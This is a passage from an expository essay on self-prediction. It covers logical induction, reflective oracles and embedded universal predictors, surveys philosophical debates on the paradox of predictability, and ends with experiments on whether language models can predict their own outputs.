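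Let Wₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.3". Each day has its own sentence, and anyone can later check whether it was true by recalculating that day's price.

Suppose the price of that day's sentence were below 0.29 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the sentence to be proved, collect $1, and then buy another. Each share would earn at least 71 cents, so the trader's profit would grow without limit, though it would never risk more than the price of one share. If the price were above 0.31 on infinitely many days, the trader could instead sell shares for more than 31 cents each and never have to pay anything, because the sentences would be false. Neither can happen in a logical inductor, so from some day on the price stays between 0.29 and 0.31. The same argument works for any narrower range around 0.3, so the prices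 converge to 0.3. With any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, they converge to p.

A trader can't make money from the last digits of the price, because the restriction on jumps stops it from relying on which side of 0.3 the price will fall. If the price is 0.29999, the sentence is true, and a share that costs about 30 cents pays $1. If the price is exactly 0.3, the sentence is false, and a seller keeps the whole 30 cents. But a trader that sells a share at 0.3 must also sell almost a whole share at 0.29999, where it loses about 70 cents. Like the traders, the agent in the 2013 construction is unsure which side its answer lies on.

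The uncertainty about each Wₙ is temporary. Once day n has passed, the market can treat that day's price as an ordinary mathematical fact, and the price of Wₙ moves towards 1 or 0.

The weakness of logical induction is that its guarantees are about the long run. *Logical Induction* proves that every sentence's price converges and that the limits are coherent, so the price of every provable sentence converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0. But the criterion doesn't limit how long any particular price takes to get close to its limit, so the price of Wₙ could be 0.9 on a given day.

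Perfect coherence at every moment would not be a useful alternative. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out that under coherent probabilities, the result of every calculation that finishes has probability 1, however long the calculation takes. An agent with such probabilities could never be unsure about a calculation it had not yet carried out.

### What a program can compute

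No program can calculate the probabilities that the 2013 construction requires, even approximately. Suppose some program could calculate P(S) to within 0.1 for every sentence S, and let R be a sentence equivalent to "the program's result for R is below 0.5". Running the program is a finite calculation, so its result can be proved in arithmetic. If the result is below 0.5, R is provable, so P(R) is 1 and the result should have been at least 0.9. Otherwise R is refutable, so P(R) is 0 and the result should have been at most 0.1.

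The same argument applies to reflective oracles. If a program could calculate the oracle's probabilities, it could work out which answer the oracle was more likely to give about it, and then always do the opposite. Its output would no longer be random, so the oracle would have to answer correctly, but its more likely answer would be wrong. Asking the oracle many times and counting the answers does not create this contradiction, because the count is random too.

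A logical inductor avoids the argument because it doesn't have to give a provable sentence a high probability immediately. It can assign R a probability today and correct it later.

| Construction | Its answer to the 30% sentence | What it gives up | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reflection | Exactly 0.3 | Exact knowledge of its own answer | No |
| Reflective oracle | Random, and "above" 70% of the time | A fixed answer to every question | No |
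| Logical induction | A price that approaches 0.3 as the days pass | Any guarantee for a particular day | Yes |

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a more general version of this trade-off. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of confirmation whose language could express real scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a learning machine could compute. Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can even define such probabilities, because it could be used to pick out the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. They then consider weaker requirements based on what is provable instead of what is true. The most natural of these can be met by probabilities that a formula defines, but not by any that a program can compute.

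### Predictors that include themselves

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, learns about its environment by considering every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to simpler ones. These hypotheses describe the environment but not AIXI itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, study agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each of these agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent in it.

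According to a classic theorem, if the agent initially gives the true universe any positive weight, its probabilities for all future events almost certainly converge to the true ones. The universe does not have to be stable, so the theorem also covers worlds in which other agents are learning.

The condition is called the grain of truth, and it is hard to meet because an agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Suppose two agents predict each other, and a designer adds the first agent's behaviour to the second agent's hypotheses. The second agent's expectations change, so it may act differently, and its new behaviour may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Adding that behaviour changes the first agent, and so on. The designer needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it, which is another fixed point.

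Meulemans and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues (2016) and Wyeth and colleagues (2025) with solving this problem for agents that leave themselves out of their hypotheses. For agents that predict themselves, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists and that agents built on it satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

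No program can be such a predictor. If one were, a simulated world could run the predictor at each step and then produce whichever outcome the predictor gave the lower probability. This world would be computable, but the predictor would never learn to predict it. So Meulemans and colleagues describe an ideal that real systems can at best approximate, as Hutter did with AIXI.

Predicting themselves also changes how these agents treat one another. The agents built on reflective oracles defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy. But an agent that predicts its own action and its copy's action together can treat its choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates. Gaifman rejected this argument in the case of identical twins. It also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own current options, which Levi and Spohn would not allow.

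Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents which satisfy the grain-of-truth condition come close to an equilibrium in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are connected to those of the others. Those beliefs can still be mistaken, because the convergence theorem covers only what actually happens. An agent that wrongly expects its copy to defect no matter what the agent itself does will always defect and see its copy do the same. All its predictions come true, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had cooperated.

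## Whether an agent can compute its own next output

No program can implement the self-predicting inductor that Meulemans and colleagues describe, but forecasting only its own next entry seems much easier for a program. Several responses to the dilemma depend on whether an agent can do this. An agent that writes "tomorrow I will output S" has to know that it will output S, while the chicken rule works only if the agent doesn't find out too early what it will do.

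An agent's forecast of its own next output can fail because the agent reads it and does something else, because the calculation takes too long, or because the output depends on facts the agent doesn't have. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about how much each reason matters.

### A device that does the opposite

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. In a deterministic universe, where the laws and the state at one time settle every later state, it could calculate the whole future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a counterpredictive device, such as a box with a red light and a green light. Entering the forecast "green" turns on the red light, and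 entering "red" turns on the green light. The box follows a simple deterministic rule and would be easy to build. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability.

Let P be the forecast and A the box's output, with 1 for green and 0 for red. The box is wired so that A = 1 − P, but the forecast is correct only if P = A. Both equations hold only when P is one half, and the forecaster can't answer one half because it has to name a colour. Randomising the answer, collecting more data or using a faster computer doesn't help.

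The forecaster may still know what will happen. Suppose it must enter a forecast by 11:59 about which light will come on at noon, and it enters "red" whenever it can't find a forecast that would come true. It can then work out that it will enter "red" and that the green light will come on. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that the forecaster can store this conclusion in its memory as a correct physical record. The conclusion would be wrong only if the forecaster entered it into the box.

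The same goes for a program that reads forecasts on its own record and prints the opposite. A forecast can be right if the program's printing rule never reads it, whether it is stored elsewhere in the program's memory or on another agent's record.

Most ways of responding to a forecast also allow a correct one. For example, a program that always prints 7 can correctly announce beforehand that it will print 7. A device with two possible outputs can always give the first, always give the second, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last rule makes every forecast wrong. With more outputs there are more such rules, but they are still a minority. If a device displays one of ten digits, and somebody picks its response to each possible forecast at random, the chance that no forecast would be correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

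People usually defy forecasts of their actions only under certain conditions, for example if they suspect that the forecaster wants to manipulate them. Rummens calls the ability to defy a forecast counterpredictive control. Somebody who has this ability can also accept a forecast, so a forecast revealed to them may well be correct.

### Whether the paradox is about determinism

Some philosophers have hoped that the paradox would allow for free will in a deterministic universe. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that it shows nothing about determinism. In his main example, a row of dominoes is about to topple, and there are two slots beyond the last domino. You have to forecast whether that domino will fall by putting a heavy block in the nearer slot if you think it will fall, or in the farther slot if you think it will stand. But a block in the nearer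 slot will prop the domino up, and a block in the farther slot will let it fall, so either forecast will be wrong.

Without the word "forecast", the task is to bring about one of two situations: either the block is in the nearer slot and the domino falls, or the block is in the farther slot and the domino stands. You fail because the laws of this small world rule out both, not because they leave any freedom. Any object can be turned into a counterpredictive device by choosing a suitable way of signalling the forecast. For example, you might have to forecast which way an atom will move by pulling it in the opposite direction.

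Syrakos is right that the failure is compatible with determinism. He is less convincing when he traces the puzzle to human observers' convention that a block in a certain slot means "it will fall". Ismael had already answered a similar worry by pointing out that the puzzle can be described purely in terms of causes, as information about the past reaching a device that overrides whatever outcome the information indicates. An agent with a record also doesn't need observers to supply the convention, because it reads its entries in the same language in which it wrote them.

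### The race between forecaster and chooser

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical system can fully predict its own future. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper saw a physical obstacle and a logical one. The physical obstacle is that once a forecaster and the thing it studies affect each other, the forecaster has to include itself in the calculation. The logical obstacle, which comes from Gödel's theorem, is that a computer can't forecast whether it will later be able to answer certain questions about the consistency of its own information. But its designer could make it return an error message in reply to such questions, and that output would be easy to forecast.

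Physical laws can determine what a machine will do even if the machine can't work it out, so Popper's conclusion that even the universe of classical physics is indeterministic doesn't follow.

The modern form of the puzzle comes from Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). In his version, the person choosing has the same information and ability to calculate as the forecaster, and so can work out the forecast without being told it and do the opposite. Scriven claimed that this unpredictability doesn't depend on indeterminism in physics, on gaps in the forecaster's knowledge or on how much the forecaster can calculate.

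Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on human unpredictability*, first published in 1966, denied the part about calculation. The forecaster has to follow the chooser's reasoning to its end, and the chooser has to copy the forecaster's reasoning and then react to it. So how much time each needs depends on how much the other uses. Suppose, for illustration, that each needs at least one second more than the other, and let f and c be the seconds that the forecaster and the chooser spend calculating:

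- The forecaster finishes only if f ≥ c + 1.
- The chooser finishes only if c ≥ f + 1.

For any given c there is a large enough f, and vice versa. But adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2, so they can't both finish, although Scriven had assumed they could. In a 1971 article, the statistician I. J. Good also treated the puzzle as a question of computing speed.

Speed doesn't matter if the forecaster has to reveal its forecast, as Ismael points out. The box reacts only after receiving the forecast. The forecaster could try to wait until the box has no time to react, but then it would hardly be predicting anything, and the 11:59 deadline rules this out. In 1970, P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans presented the puzzle as an equation that may have no solution. Syrakos considers their analysis the clearest to date, and it explains well why being faster doesn't help the forecaster.

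### A program that simulates itself

A program can run out of time even if it doesn't intend to defy anything. By the same trick as in the diagonal lemma, a programmer can give a program access to its own complete code. Suppose the program then follows these steps:

1. Run a copy of this program and wait for its output.
2. Print the same output.

The copy begins by running another copy, which runs a third, and so on. No copy ever reaches step 2, so the program never prints anything. The same happens if step 2 is "print the opposite". Two FairBots would also run forever if they ran each other's code instead of searching for proofs.

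A time limit breaks the loop. Suppose the program stops the copy after a million steps and prints 0 if the copy hasn't finished. The copy also has to run its own copy for up to a million steps and then print the result, so it doesn't finish in time, and the program prints 0. Anyone can work this out in a few lines without running the program, and so could a program that reasons about the code instead of executing it.

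Syrakos describes how a simulation of this kind stalls in the domino example. A computer in a sealed room simulates everything in the room, including itself, and will use the result to decide where to put the block. The simulation runs normally until the simulated computer has to move the block. To continue, the real computer needs the forecast it is still calculating. It could guess that the domino will fall, but the simulation then shows the domino standing. If it starts again with that result as its guess, the simulation shows the domino falling, so the guess never matches the result.

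He also argues that no computer can predict its own complete future state, even if it doesn't have to announce the prediction. Each bit of its present memory can represent only one bit of its future memory, so a computer with N bits of memory would need all of them to store the forecast, leaving none to compute it. The exception is an idle computer, whose future state is the same as its present one.

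His other argument supposes that a computer could predict itself at twice the speed of events. After t seconds it would hold a description of its state at 2t seconds. That state would include a description of its state at 4t seconds, and so on, so a finite memory would contain an infinite future. This argument is less persuasive because a sealed deterministic computer with N bits has at most 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and its whole future contains only a finite amount of information.

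The argument about memory is better, but it applies only to complete predictions that can't be compressed. An agent usually needs to predict only one line of its future output. Suppose a program is about to add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time and print the total. Before it starts, it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to announce that the total will be 500,000,500,000. This prediction takes a handful of steps, while computing the total by addition takes a million.

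### What the agent does not know

A program that prints the outdoor temperature at noon can't determine with certainty at eleven what it will print. Even if it has its complete code and plenty of time, it doesn't yet have the noon reading. This obstacle disappears once the program gets the reading, and it doesn't exist for a program whose output depends on nothing outside it.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers whether missing information could also explain why Laplace's intelligence fails. Nobody inside the universe can measure a quantity with infinite precision or calculate with infinitely many digits, and small errors can grow over time. But one can build a box that tolerates small errors, such as one that lights up green whenever a lever is within a certain range. A forecaster with imperfect data could predict what such a box will do if it didn't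 have to reveal the forecast. So imprecision limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict, but it doesn't explain the paradox.

In her 2019 article, Ismael proposes a more fundamental limit. Even if you knew everything that has happened up to now at every place you have heard of, that wouldn't settle what will happen in the next second, because something you haven't heard of might interfere. You would also need to know that your list of places is complete, and no amount of observation can establish that. Relativity adds to the problem because nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences on any event in your future come from places that can't have affected you yet.

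Ismael compares a forecaster that knows the total state to a time machine. In an example by the philosopher of physics John Earman, a rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on. A sensor turns the switch on if it detects the probe arriving, and otherwise the switch stays off. The rocket therefore fires if and only if it doesn't. Feeding complete information about the future into a counterpredictive device would create the same kind of loop, and Ismael argues that no such information is available.

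This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside the universe could be Laplace's intelligence. But the forecaster at the red and green box doesn't need to know the total state. If it knows the wiring and nothing disturbs the box, it knows what each forecast would cause, and it still can't enter a correct one.

Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later abandoned. On this Humean view, the laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future, and don't force events to happen. If your future contains a working counterpredictive device, you can't now both know the laws and correctly calculate what follows from them. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin think no such explanation is necessary, because a correct forecast and a working device are simply incompatible. Dorst grants that we can't demand an explanation but thinks we should prefer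 one, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He finds it mysterious that a future event could prevent you from knowing something today. The mystery is smaller if you can't reveal the forecast, rather than can't know it, since revealing it is an ordinary event that comes before the device reacts.

### Forecasters inside and outside the universe

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by distinguishing a forecaster inside the universe from one outside it. As Takács explains, they argued that even with unlimited knowledge and computing power, the inside forecaster fails if it has to reveal its forecast to a device that does the opposite.

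In a deterministic universe, the initial state determines both the inside forecaster's announcement P and the device's action A. An outside observer can make a further forecast, P*, which isn't an event in that universe and therefore affects nothing in it. The observer can always choose P* to equal A. For the inside forecaster to be right, P must equal A, but the initial state may determine different values for the two. They can still agree if the announcement has little effect on what it predicts, as when an astronomer forecasts Jupiter's position.

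Victor Gijsbers objects that being outside the universe doesn't help the observer if something inside the universe could run the observer's forecasting procedure. A device could then compute the forecast itself and do the opposite, without anyone revealing it. Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. If some program H did, one could write a program D that applies H to D, runs forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever", so H would be wrong about D.

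Syrakos replies that Turing's result concerns what programs do with no time limit, whereas the paradox is about what a box does by noon. Running a program for a trillion steps always shows what it does in those steps. But Turing's argument also works with a time limit. If a method forecasts what any program will print and always answers within a million steps, one can write a program that runs the method on its own code and then prints something else. This program takes slightly more than a million steps. The method's forecast for it is wrong, though an observer can still find the output by running the program for longer.

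Rummens also points out that if the outside observer switches to another procedure, the device can't adjust, because it has no information about the observer. He accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but thinks that it relies on artificial conditions and that we can learn little from it about how people respond to forecasts. He also denies that undecidability is the source of every version of the paradox, since anyone who knows the set-up can work out what will happen in the example where the forecaster enters "red" by default. He suggests dropping the idea of an outside forecaster, because it isn't clear what powers such a being would have.

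Takács agrees with Gijsbers and applies MacKay's argument to an agent, Peter, who sees a correct calculation of his own decision on a monitor. The same objection applies, since Peter may read the forecast and still decide as predicted. Takács also takes Turing's proof to show that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. That is much too strong, because the proof shows only that no single method works for every program. A particular program can still be predictable, such as one that always prints 7.

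In an open review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon who tries to predict whether he himself will move in exactly one hour. The demon knows that he can go against any prediction he makes, and ends up in "predictive paralysis". Dzhafarov compares this with the Liar, but it is closer to the self-denying sentence G, since the demon can predict wrongly or predict nothing without contradiction. Unlike the box, he can also choose to do what he predicted, which makes the prediction correct.

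### Ismael's open future

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael uses the effect of forecasts on what they are about to explain why the future seems open. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent uses its beliefs about the world to decide what to do, and its actions change the world.
2. Actions leave traces later, not earlier. Someone who walks along a beach leaves footprints afterwards. Physicists explain this by the highly ordered state of the early universe, which is also why we have records of the past and none of the future.
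3. So what an agent believes about its future can affect whether the belief comes true, but what it believes about its past can't.
4. Whatever the agent predicts about its own actions, it can respond by doing something else. It therefore can't settle what it will do by predicting it and has to decide.

According to Ismael, this openness is more than ignorance, because an agent's thinking about its own future can affect what happens, much as reaching for an object floating in water pushes it away. A traveller watching a landscape come into view, by contrast, only learns about what was already there. The effect is strongest for the agent's own voluntary movements and weakens with distance. No decision will prevent the next eclipse, but someone who has made a difficult choice may reverse it in anger when a partner says "I knew you'd do that".

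The argument explains well why looking for more evidence is often the wrong way to find out what one will do. Step 4 is weaker, because being able to defy a forecast is different from being disposed to defy it. A truthful agent could write G at any moment, but it can be certain that it won't. An agent that keeps its promises can count on doing what it promised to do on Friday. In both cases the agent's beliefs affect what it does, yet its forecast is stable. Ismael recognises that forecasts can also bring about what they predict, and such forecasts make the future easier to know. Her argument fits an undecided agent better than one that has settled on a policy.

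Ismael goes further and says that, for an agent inside the universe, there is no well-defined conception of a whole universe that already exists independently of what the agent does. But even if an event depends on my decision, there may still be a fact about what I will decide. Ismael accepts that, described from outside, the universe is a single four-dimensional whole that doesn't unfold, though she adds that nobody has this outside view. The openness she describes is therefore relative to the agent, like the openness Nesov found in an agent whose theory can't prove what it will do.

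### Self-prediction in language models

A language model writes text piece by piece, and its input at each step includes what it has already written, so it has something like a record. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and co-authors (2024) tested whether such models can predict their own behaviour. They trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to answer questions about their own responses to a prompt, such as whether the response would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model predicted it, which Binder and co-authors took as evidence that it had some access to facts about itself that weren't in the examples. The method worked only on simple tasks. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they tested 21 open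 models on grammar and word prediction. A model's answers about its own word probabilities matched them no better than a very similar model's answers would be expected to.

These experiments measure whether a model has information about itself, and they avoid the other two obstacles. The questions concern short answers, so time is not a problem. When Binder and co-authors recorded a model's actual response to a prompt, the input didn't include the model's earlier forecast. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model can correctly forecast what it will write after reading its own forecast.
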